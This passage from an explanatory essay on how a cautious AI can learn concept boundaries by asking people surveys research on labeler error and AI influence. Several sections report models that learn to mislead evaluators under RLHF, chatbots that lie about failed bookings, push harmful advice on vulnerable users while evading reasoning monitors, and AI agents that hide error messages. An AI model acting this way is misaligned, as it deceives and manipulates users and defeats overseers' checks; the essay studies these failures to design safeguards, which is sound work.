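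A riggable process can also lead an AI to give up reward with certainty. If asking Ana loses the AI 1 point whatever the label, and she is certain to say yes, the AI still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 points after her yes and only 1 point after Ben's no. Yet under either label, asking her only subtracts a point. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never gives up reward in this way, while every riggable process would lead to it under some relabelling of its goals.

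They also trained simple agents on a 12-square grid. Money lies one square north of the start and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. Every move carries a penalty of 0.1. They counted the mother's answer as correct.

| Parents' answers | What the agent learns to do | Its true reward | Reward for following the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
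| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown and independent | asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 on average | 5.0 on average |

In the top row, the agent makes a pointless trip because an answer counts only once the agent has heard it. In the middle row, it avoids both parents because an unanswered question leaves it with half of the banker's reward. The agent is a table of values for 36 situations and has no model of parents, so it does this steering without intent.

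A conservative AI has less reason to avoid questions, since it must treat an unanswered question as a no. It gains by not asking only if it can act anyway, for example by making a strange plan look familiar enough not to set off the query trigger. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Widening a concept one human answer at a time is such a process, so designers can realistically hope only to reduce the AI's influence, not remove it.

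### Training models on approval

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model better at its work or only better at getting approval.

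One of their models answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and another wrote programs. They hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers, with three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. They paid more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
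|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings from the same task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. The evaluators spent about as long on each output as they had before, so they weren't putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

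In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report a serious weakness they found in the experiment's code. The program cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the model that predicted the ratings never saw the stories at all. The first model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could improve only by sounding convincing. Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general chatbot ratings, using full stories and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They didn't repeat the tests with people or rerun the other two versions. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

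The original team replied that they limited the evaluators' information by design, because real evaluators often lack it too. That doesn't make the experiment good evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it does make it more relevant to boundary cases, where the labeler may see only a short description. The two sets of results together suggest that a model learns to persuade when it has no honest way to earn approval. A conservative AI can be in that position if people would reject every plan it has. The resemblance is weaker in other respects, because the evaluators judged answers that were objectively right or wrong, and their verdicts didn't give the model permission to do anything.

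Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied feedback from a model's own users, such as a thumbs up. A language model played the users, and the chatbot started out with ordinary safety training. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed with an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error. After training, the chatbot told them the booking had worked or discouraged them from travelling. In another setting, users were unsure about doing something harmful, such as trying a drug. Those who went ahead had a good time at first and rated the chatbot more highly, so it learned to encourage users to go ahead.

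The chatbot could also tell users apart. In a therapy setting, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users responsive to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. When it wrote out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A check that searched the reasoning for bad intentions would have missed most of the harmful advice.

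Williams and colleagues simulated the users and built them to reward bad behavior, and they admit that the setting with harmful choices is unrealistic. But their comparison between users and paid raters is worrying for a conservative AI, because an AI that queries its own user may have months of conversations from which to learn that person's weaknesses. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can't adapt to the rater in this way.

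### Suggestions and arguments

A machine can change people's labels without being trained on approval. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to mark the themes in quotes from community conversations, such as whether a speaker was hesitant about vaccines. Some saw only the quote. Others also saw labels suggested by a language model, shown as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or already highlighted in the form.

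People followed the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. They felt more confident with suggestions but didn't work any faster. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as people without suggestions, so inattention alone doesn't explain the effect. When Schroeder and colleagues graded the model against the new labels, its measured performance improved.

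This experiment comes closest to a boundary query, because the themes were subjective and more than one label was defensible. Nobody had trained the model to win agreement. A kitchen AI that writes "I think this counts as a burrito, is that right?" could therefore get more yeses than one that only lists the ingredients. But the people in the experiment were labeling someone else's themes, and users may be harder to sway about their own dinner. Some of the suggestions may also have been better than the labels people would have chosen alone.

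Persuasion experiments show how far an AI can move people when it tries. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI or a human persuader. In the first two, AI moved them by an average of 13.9 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. Elite debaters moved them by 8.3 points, or 9.7 after coaching against the AI that had beaten them. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

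The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true. People were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of its claims were inaccurate.

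Among the people who answered again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is less reassuring for a conservative concept than for public opinion. If a user is briefly enthusiastic about a new ingredient and the AI records a yes, the concept may stay wider after the user has changed their mind.

These were typically 14-minute conversations about politics, and researchers had told the AI to persuade. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also prompted a model to manipulate 10,101 people in three countries. The model changed beliefs and behavior, but the results differed between public policy, finance and health. Tests on one subject may therefore reveal little about another, such as whether a new ingredient is acceptable. Both studies measure what an AI can do when instructed, so they don't show that an AI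 would argue for its own plans during a query.

### Taking the choices away from the AI

The easiest remedy for an AI steering through its choice of questions is for people to write the query rule in advance. If every question about corn goes to Ana, the AI can't shift the expected label by asking Ben instead. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm does something similar when it asks at random, because the AI doesn't choose when to ask those questions.

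The rule should also limit repeated questions. Suppose Ana wrongly approves a bad burrito 5% of the time, and her mistakes are independent. If the AI asks her about twenty nearly identical bad burritos, the chance of at least one wrong yes is about 64%. Her no to one burrito should therefore also count as a no to close variants. The AI would still have some influence over which questions come up, because it designs the plans that lead to them.

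A separate system could select and describe the cases. It would list a burrito's ingredients from the kitchen's records rather than the cooking AI's summary. Claude Code's auto mode similarly hides the agent's explanations from the classifier. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest keeping the descriptions short, although a short description can leave out something important.

Separation works only if the second system has no incentive to get a yes. If its training rewards approval, it has the same incentive as the AI it replaced. It can also miss harmful behaviour. When Williams and colleagues used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but discouraged more users from booking, which the filter was worse at recognising. Adding ordinary safety training didn't help much either, though it improved the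 chatbot's scores on standard safety tests.

Arbital also mentions a more drastic form of separation, a "behaviorist genie", which understands the material world very well but is not allowed to model human minds in much detail. Such an AI would struggle to plan a persuasive argument. But the agent on the grid steered without any model of its parents, so this restriction wouldn't prevent steering that training had rewarded.

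### Learning what the person would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose that an agent learn from the answer people would have given if it hadn't influenced them. They compare three instructions about a reward written in an envelope. If someone wrote the reward an hour ago, the agent can't change it. If someone will write it in an hour, the agent can write its own reward instead. If the instruction refers to the reward that someone *would have written* if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent can still tamper with the envelope but gains nothing by doing so.

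To apply this, designers choose a default policy and define the right label in each world by what would happen under it:

P(yes | *w*) = Σ P(*h* | default policy, *w*) × P(yes | *h*), summed over all histories *h*.

If the default is to ask Ana, the label is whatever Ana would say. The AI may still ask Ben, but his answer matters only as evidence of what Ana would say. In the grid experiment, the default was to walk to the mother. Agents trained this way earned the rewards in the last column of the table, so they neither made pointless trips nor avoided bad news.

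This can make any learning process uninfluenceable in theory. But the designers have to know whose answer should count, and the AI has to estimate an answer that it may never observe. For a novel case, that estimate is a predicted yes, with all the problems of predicted answers. There may also be no natural default, because a user who has never heard of an ingredient has no opinion until someone describes it, and any description has some influence.

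Designers could approximate the idea with an experiment that shows some labelers the AI's description and others a plain one written by somebody else, as Schroeder and colleagues did with their comparison group. If 80% approve after reading the AI's version and 60% after the plain one, the 20-point difference is probably due to the description, and the AI shouldn't treat it as a reason to widen its concept. This is practical for a concept that many people share, but not when only one person can answer, because their first answer would bias their second.

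### No reward for a yes

Designers could also try to make the AI indifferent to the answer. If the kitchen AI got 10 points whether or not corn counted, it would expect 10 points from asking either Ana or Ben, so it would have no reason to prefer one of them. But it would also have no reason to propose burritos that anyone wants, and if asking had any downside for it, it would avoid asking whenever it could.

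A more practical version keeps approvals out of training and rewards the AI for how its work turns out. Wen and colleagues' models misled people much less when they were rewarded for actual correctness. This approach requires someone to find out the truth later, at least for a sample of cases, and it can't make up for irreversible harm. Even if training never rewards approvals directly, they remain useful to the AI because they let it finish the task.

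*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a way to keep using imperfect judges. In one of its experiments, a small language model checks a user's answers to one-digit sums, and the training reward depends partly on agreeing with the user. Each problem comes with a label for how easily the judge is swayed. All the judges in training can be swayed to some degree, but after training the model is given the label for a judge that can't be swayed at all. The hope is that the model will associate flattery with easily swayed judges and stop flattering when it gets this label. This depends on the model extrapolating to a kind of judge absent from its training, and a conservative AI would be extrapolating on the cases where a wrong guess matters most.

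An AI can affect people's answers even when it has no stake in them. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, people accepted the model's labels even though the model gained nothing when they did. Removing the AI's reward for a yes is therefore not enough, and its descriptions must also be plain and not reveal which answer it expects.

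## Mistakes people make when labeling unfamiliar cases

Even when an AI has no influence over its labeler, the labeler will give some wrong answers. Some of these mistakes come from tiredness, but an alert and honest person can also mislabel an unfamiliar case. They may not be able to tell what the case is, or they may lack a fact that would change their mind. The question may have no settled answer, or the person's standard may have shifted since the last case they judged. Fixing one of these problems often doesn't help with the others.

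### Cases that people can't recognise

In 1992, Eric Baum and Kevin Lang described an attempt to train a neural network to read handwriting by having the learning program generate images and ask people to label them. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, reports that many of the images were unrecognisable hybrid characters. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, describe a typical question as a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7. People answered so inconsistently that the attempt failed.

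Asking about the blurred image makes sense mathematically, because it is the midpoint between a case that belongs and a case that doesn't. The search that finds a user's spice limit in ten questions also asks about midpoints. That works for spice because each midpoint is another level the user can taste, but the midpoint between two images of digits usually isn't a digit. Clearer images wouldn't fully solve the problem, because people are typically quite inconsistent about a concept's exact boundary, as Angluin and colleagues note from studies in cognitive psychology.

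People usually avoid these mistakes by asking only about cases that occur naturally, such as digits that somebody wrote. A conservative AI can't always do this, because it needs permission for things that don't exist yet. It can still prefer new cases that people can picture. For example, people know what a bean burrito is even if nobody in the kitchen has made one before.

It also helps to show how the new case differs from a familiar one. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues, 2025) describes Mocha, a text-labeling tool built on this idea. Mocha uses a language model to write variations on a sentence the user has already labeled. It shows the unchanged words in gray and the changed words in black, so the user can see exactly which difference to judge.

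Made-up cases cause less trouble when an experiment can label them instead of a person. Settles describes a laboratory robot that designed its own experiments on yeast, mixing a growth medium and checking whether a mutant strain thrived in it. The robot's materials cost a third as much as if it had always run the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as if it had chosen experiments at random. A kitchen AI could likewise have a laboratory test an odd sauce for known poisons, though the test wouldn't show whether anyone would want to eat it.

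### Cases that look fine

When asked whether a burrito that contains ricin is a burrito, the user says yes because it looks like all the others. They would have said no if they had known about the ricin.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what an AI learns from people who see only part of what happened. In the main example, an AI is supposed to install two programs, and the user sees only a log. The AI can add an instruction that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the AI may have skipped it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error. Someone who doesn't suspect a hidden error will prefer this log to one that shows an error, so training on their preferences teaches the AI to hide errors.

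Lang and colleagues assume that a person who sees an observation *o* considers everything that could have produced it, weighs each possibility by how likely they think it is, and judges by the average:

perceived value = Σ B(*s* | *o*) × value(*s*), summed over all possible courses of events *s*.

B(*s* | *o*) is the user's belief that *s* happened, given what they saw. Suppose a user values a safe burrito at 10 and a poisoned one at −1,000, and thinks a normal-looking burrito is 99.9% likely to be safe. The perceived value is 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99, so the user says yes. If the burrito is poisoned, they have overestimated its value by about 1,009.

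The user's 0.1% is reasonable given their experience with burritos made by cooks, but it is wrong for burritos that an AI found by searching through everything it could make. Lang and colleagues point out that the error would disappear if the user knew exactly how the AI chooses its actions and reasoned perfectly about the consequences, but they call this unrealistic.

More labels don't necessarily help. A strange user might value a poisoned burrito at +1,000 and a safe one at about 8. For this user, too, a normal-looking burrito has a perceived value of 8.99, so both users give the same answers to every question about normal-looking burritos. Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can remain after unlimited comparisons, even if the AI knows exactly what the person believes. In the software example, the comparisons can't rule out that the person places enormous value on installations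 in which the AI suppressed the error messages.

Training that accounts for what the person can see helps when the ambiguity is small. In four tests with a simulated person, standard training never produced the best behavior, but a version that modelled the person's limited view did in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three to luck. They also suggest giving people complete information about some cases, which would be expensive, and incomplete information about the rest.

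A conservative AI could reserve the more demanding checks for new ingredients. It should also store what the user saw along with their answer. If the user said yes after seeing only a photograph, that answer is evidence about how a burrito may look, and the AI shouldn't use it to widen the range of fillings it accepts.

Labelers can also make mistakes by being too suspicious. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a successful installation leaves no message in the log unless the AI turns on detailed output. A user who assumes that a missing message means the AI skipped the step will reward it for filling the log with details they would rather not read. A kitchen AI with such a user might attach a long laboratory report to every request, making the one line that matters easier to miss.

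### Questions with no settled answer

Sometimes the labeler knows every relevant fact about a case, and it is still unclear whether the concept applies. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this feature of concepts *open texture*. In a 1945 essay, he imagined a creature that looks and behaves like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Past use of the word "cat" doesn't determine whether this creature is one.

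Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people already hesitate over familiar shades, and they could fix that by agreeing on more precise rules. More precise rules can't eliminate open texture, because nobody can list every situation that might arise. An AI that searches for new ways to do things is especially likely to produce situations that nobody has listed.

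The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is much less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. A dictionary won't settle the matter, so whoever enforces the rule has to weigh the quiet of the park against the children's pleasure.

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that even the plain cases depend on what a rule is for. He imagined residents who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule should keep it out. A labeler asked only "Is this a vehicle?" will say yes, and an AI that uses this answer to decide what to keep out of the park may wrongly exclude the memorial. The AI should therefore ask about the decision it has to make, such as whether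 the truck may stand in the park.

Ordinary concepts can be just as unsettled. In *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) had nine people in two groups define "healthy food" and then label the same 200 images. The participants started from the same short description as a model that classified the images without further guidance. On average, participants in one group accepted 33% of the images that the model had labeled healthy, while those in the other accepted 73%. The groups were very small and had used different methods to define the concept, but everyone saw the same images, so missing facts can't explain much of the difference.

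### Standards that shift between questions

A person can also disagree with their own earlier answers. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students a series of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some of the students. Those students began to say "blue" for dots they had earlier said were not blue. The other students' judgments hardly changed.

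The effect was hard to prevent. It appeared when the researchers told people that blue dots would definitely become less common, when they told people to be consistent, and when they also paid people for consistency. It appeared whether blue dots became less common gradually or suddenly. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer dots blue.

Another of the experiments resembles a boundary query more closely. People played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed studies. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, people began to reject more of the ambiguous ones.

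For a conservative AI, the direction of the shift probably depends on which cases the labeler stops seeing. If dangerous proposals become rare, the labeler may get stricter, which would exclude some good burritos but harm nobody. The query trigger also filters out ordinary burritos, because the AI doesn't ask about cases it already accepts. A labeler who spends weeks judging strange wraps without seeing a normal burrito might start calling more of them burritos, and each yes would widen the concept. This risk is plausible but undemonstrated, since Levari and colleagues didn't test anything like it and showed each dot for only half a second.

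Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that the shift depends on whether people learn the right answers. They repeated the dot experiment online and analysed results from 51 people, who each did the task with and without feedback. When blue dots fell from 50% to 10% of the total, people called more dots blue without feedback, as before, but fewer when they were told after each dot whether they had been right.

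The proposed explanation is that people who get no feedback notice they are saying yes less often and may compensate by saying it more, while people who get feedback notice that most of their mistakes now come from wrongly saying yes, so they say yes less often.

A labeler who answers boundary queries usually gets no feedback, because the AI asks about cases for which nobody has recorded the right answer. Designers could mix in some ordinary burritos and some obvious fakes and tell the labeler how they did on those, which would also keep the clear cases common. Lyu and colleagues' second experiment, which used rounded and bumpy shapes, suggests that the benefit of feedback could last for a while. People who had first done the task with feedback didn't widen their concept when the feedback stopped. In the color experiment, though, people widened it whether or not they had already had feedback.

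Feedback carries a risk when the labeler is looking for danger. Lyu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people searched simulated airport X-rays for guns and knives. When the share of bags with weapons fell from 50% to 2%, people missed a considerably larger share of the weapons. The test cases should therefore include plenty of dangerous burritos as well as harmless ones, although each test case takes some of the labeler's time.

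The order of the questions also affects people's answers. Egré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013) had people categorize colored squares that changed step by step from one color to another, such as green to blue. People switched labels early, so those who had started from green were more likely to call a middle shade blue than those who had started from blue.

This is mildly reassuring about drift, because a user who judges slightly hotter burritos one after another might object sooner than expected instead of never objecting. But the evidence comes from experiments on colors, and the effect also means that the AI could get a different boundary by asking in the opposite order. Suppose a user who starts with mild burritos first says "too hot" at 380 on the spice scale, but the same user, starting with very hot ones, first says "fine" at 460. A conservative AI should accept only burritos below 380,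 which the user approved in both directions.

### How the errors add up

Even a small error rate becomes serious over many questions. If each query has a 2% chance of producing a wrong yes, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong yes in 50 queries is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

The AI could ask three people each time and go with the majority. It would then get a wrong yes only if at least two of them were wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%. Over 50 queries, the chance of at least one wrong yes falls to about 6%.

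That calculation depends heavily on independence. People who look at the same photograph of a poisoned burrito will all make the same mistake.

| Where the 2% comes from | One labeler, 50 queries | Majority of three, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Each labeler errs independently | 64% | 6% |
| Half from cases that fool everyone | 64% | 40% |
| All from cases that fool everyone | 64% | 64% |

In the middle row, replacing the three labelers with a hundred would lower the 40% by less than one percentage point, because the cases that fool everyone keep it at 39.5% or above. Asking the same person repeatedly has the same limitation. Angluin and colleagues distinguish errors that vary between attempts, which repetition can correct, from *persistent* errors, where the person gives the same wrong answer every time.

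More labelers help most when they know different things. For example, one could see the recipe, another the laboratory report and a third the finished burrito. A kitchen AI unsure about a strange sauce would do better to ask one chemist than three more cooks. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) compares about 60 methods for choosing questions in more realistic conditions, including methods that choose whom to ask. In its example, experts with different backgrounds judge how much solar power a local electricity grid could take. The experts may disagree, have no time or find a grid too difficult to judge, and they may charge different amounts.

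A stricter voting rule also suits a conservative AI. If all three labelers have to say yes, independent errors let a bad case through only 8 times in a million. But if each labeler wrongly refuses 10% of good cases, the rule rejects 27% of them. That is often acceptable, because a wrong no usually means only that the user doesn't get a particular burrito.

The strict rule is also less likely to give a clear yes to a question with no settled answer. If the public is evenly split on whether a toy car is a vehicle, a majority of three randomly chosen people will say yes half the time, but all three will say yes only one time in eight.

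Asking about related cases can expose some errors that repeating the same question can't. A labeler who is thinking of primes and wrongly says yes to 9 might make the same mistake if asked again, but would probably say no to 15. The AI should therefore sometimes ask about cases that all its remaining hypotheses include.

### "I can't tell"

Many wrong yeses come from people who would rather not have answered. Angluin and colleagues therefore study labelers who may say "I don't know". They prove that if a program can learn a class of concepts efficiently despite some wrong answers, it can also learn that class efficiently despite the same amount of "I don't know" answers. For at least one class, learning takes vastly more questions when labelers give wrong answers than when they say "I don't know". But the main results also rely on a second kind of question, in which someone examines the program's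 whole rule and either confirms that it is right or names a case it gets wrong, and no user could do that for an AI's concept of a burrito.

A conservative AI should leave a case outside the concept when people answer "I don't know", because it may act on the classification. In one version of Angluin and colleagues' setting, the program may classify such a case either way. They reason that if people can't tell whether a blur is a 5, it doesn't matter what the program calls it. They also mention a model by Frazier and others that suits a conservative AI better, in which the program has to learn which cases belong, which don't and which the teacher can't classify.

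The AI should also find out why the person can't tell. If the picture is unclear, it can provide a better one. If the person wants to know what is in the sauce, it can list the ingredients. If they have never thought about the question, they may mainly need time to think.

Answering "I don't know" is safe and has little downside, but it works only when people realise that they don't know. The user looking at the poisoned burrito feels sure, and the people whose concept of blue had widened seem to have felt sure too, judging from their answers.

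### Accepting a case provisionally

The AI could let a yes cover only one action and wait before adding the case to the concept. A second person could review the case later, or the kitchen could wait to see whether the customer gets ill. If these checks catch 80% of wrong yeses, the chance that a query widens the concept by mistake falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance of at least one such mistake in 50 queries falls from 64% to 18%.

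A later check doesn't help a customer who has already eaten the burrito. Provisional acceptance is therefore suitable only when the first attempt can't do serious harm, for example because the AI can undo it or try it on a small sample. Some harm also takes longer to appear than any reasonable waiting period. If the same labeler reviews the case after a month of labeling strange wraps, they may approve it again because their standard is still too wide, so the reviewer should compare it with the original burritos.

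### Working out what one means before answering

Agile Deliberation, a system that Wang and colleagues published in December 2025, helps people decide what they mean before an AI relies on their labels. The researchers studied 20 definitions written by professional content moderators and interviewed five moderators. The moderators usually started with a rough definition and refined it by looking for difficult images. One such image for the concept "beautiful images" showed an industrial site that had become a park. The moderators said that finding these images was slow and often frustrating.

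The system automates much of this work:

1. The user names a concept, such as "healthy food". A language model divides it into narrower categories, such as fresh fruit or fried fast food, and shows sample images. The user marks each category as inside or outside the concept, or discards it.
2. The model suggests searches for borderline images, such as salads with heavy mayonnaise dressing. The system groups the results and selects a small batch that raises a single question, such as how much creamy sauce a healthy dish may contain.
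3. The user labels the batch, sees how the model classified each image and explains any disagreement. One explanation might be that this salad has too much cream but a light drizzle would be fine.
4. The model writes several revised definitions. The system keeps the one that best fits all of the user's labels so far, and the user can edit it. The process then returns to step 2.

Wang and colleagues deliberately don't choose the images the model is least confident about, because a model is often confident about images that people find ambiguous and unsure about images that people find clear.

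Each of the nine participants took part in two 90-minute sessions. They defined one concept with Agile Deliberation and another by hand, with an image search engine and an automatically written definition as a reference. The concepts were "healthy food" and "paid to play", which covers images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. Participants then labeled 200 new images, and the researchers compared their labels with those of a model that used their definitions. The table gives the F1 score and the precision, which is the share of images the model accepted that the participant also accepted. "Before" means the model had only the initial short description.

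| Concept and method | F1 before | F1 after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.59 | 35% | 57% |
| Paid to play, by hand | 0.43 | 0.51 | 29% | 42% |
| Healthy food, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.58 | 33% | 44% |
| Healthy food, by hand | 0.82 | 0.79 | 73% | 80% |

Final scores with Agile Deliberation also averaged about 7 points higher than those of a system that expanded the definition without consulting anyone. Participants reported that Agile Deliberation took less effort and caused less stress than working by hand, and all nine preferred it. One participant explained why working by hand was difficult: "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions."

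The model improved by narrowing its concept of healthy food. It stopped accepting many images that the participants would have rejected, but it also began to miss some that they would have accepted. Narrowing is the right direction for a conservative concept, but the result is still far too wide. On average, participants rejected more than half of the images that the model accepted as healthy food after deliberation.

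The comparison between the two methods is weak, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The people who defined healthy food by hand started with a score of 0.82, so they had much less room to improve. When the researchers gave the finished definitions to two other models, both kinds still helped with "paid to play", but the ones written by hand helped more. The scores also measure only whether the model matched the participants straight after the session, not whether people would stand by their definitions a week later.

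In step 4, the system judges each new definition partly by labels from earlier rounds, which the person may have given before working out what they meant. This weakness matters more as the person's views change. The system could treat early labels as provisional, show the person any that conflict with the latest definition, and ask whether the label or the definition should change.

Mocha supports a similar kind of reflection. Gebreegziabher and colleagues give the example of someone who defines a sandwich as two slices of bread with meat in between. Asked about grilled cheese, the person realises that any filling will do. In a study with 18 people, participants said the tool helped them understand both the data and the model. Such reflection can resolve people's uncertainty about what they want, but it can't reveal hidden facts about a case, such as whether a burrito contains ricin.

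### When the answer makes the concept

Wang and colleagues would have liked each participant to define the same concept with both methods, but decided against it because the first session would already have fixed where the person drew the boundary. If so, the sessions helped create the participants' definitions and didn't just uncover existing ones.

One objection is that if full information about a case doesn't settle whether the concept applies, the labeler's answer can't be a false acceptance or a false rejection. It would define the concept rather than reveal it, so there would be no correct answer for the AI to learn.

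Hart accepted much of this for the law. He thought that when an unforeseen case such as the toy car comes up, officials have to choose between competing interests, and that their choice makes the rule's aim more definite. The objection seems right about cases like that one, but it doesn't apply to the poisoned burrito, which nearly everyone would reject if they knew the facts.

A labeler who is free to choose a label can still choose badly. They may not know something important, or they may contradict an earlier decision that they still stand by. They may also have no right to make the decision. For example, a user can decide alone whether their own dinner counts as a burrito, but not what a restaurant may serve to everyone else as one.

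The objection does change what the AI should learn from an answer. When a labeler already has a rule in mind, a yes to 9 is evidence about that rule, which the AI can use to work out whether 15 belongs. But if the labeler had no rule and could have gone either way on 9, their yes is only weak evidence about 15. Discarding every hypothesis that excludes 9 would then widen the concept beyond what the labeler has decided. Instead, the AI should accept 9 and ask separately about 15, or ask the labeler to choose a rule that covers both.

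It also makes the order of the questions more important. A park keeper who is asked first about wheelchairs, then mobility scooters, then electric bicycles may end up allowing all three. If the first question is about motorcycles, the same keeper may ban anything with a motor, including the scooters. The keeper had neither result in mind beforehand, so the learning process can't be uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. This is a strong reason for people, not the AI, to choose which open questions to raise and in what order.

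It may be hard to tell an open question from one that the labeler finds difficult. One test is to give several people the same facts and enough time, and see whether they still disagree. Another is to show the same person the original examples a few weeks later and ask again. If the answers still differ, the AI should keep the case outside the concept until someone with the authority to decide has ruled on it.
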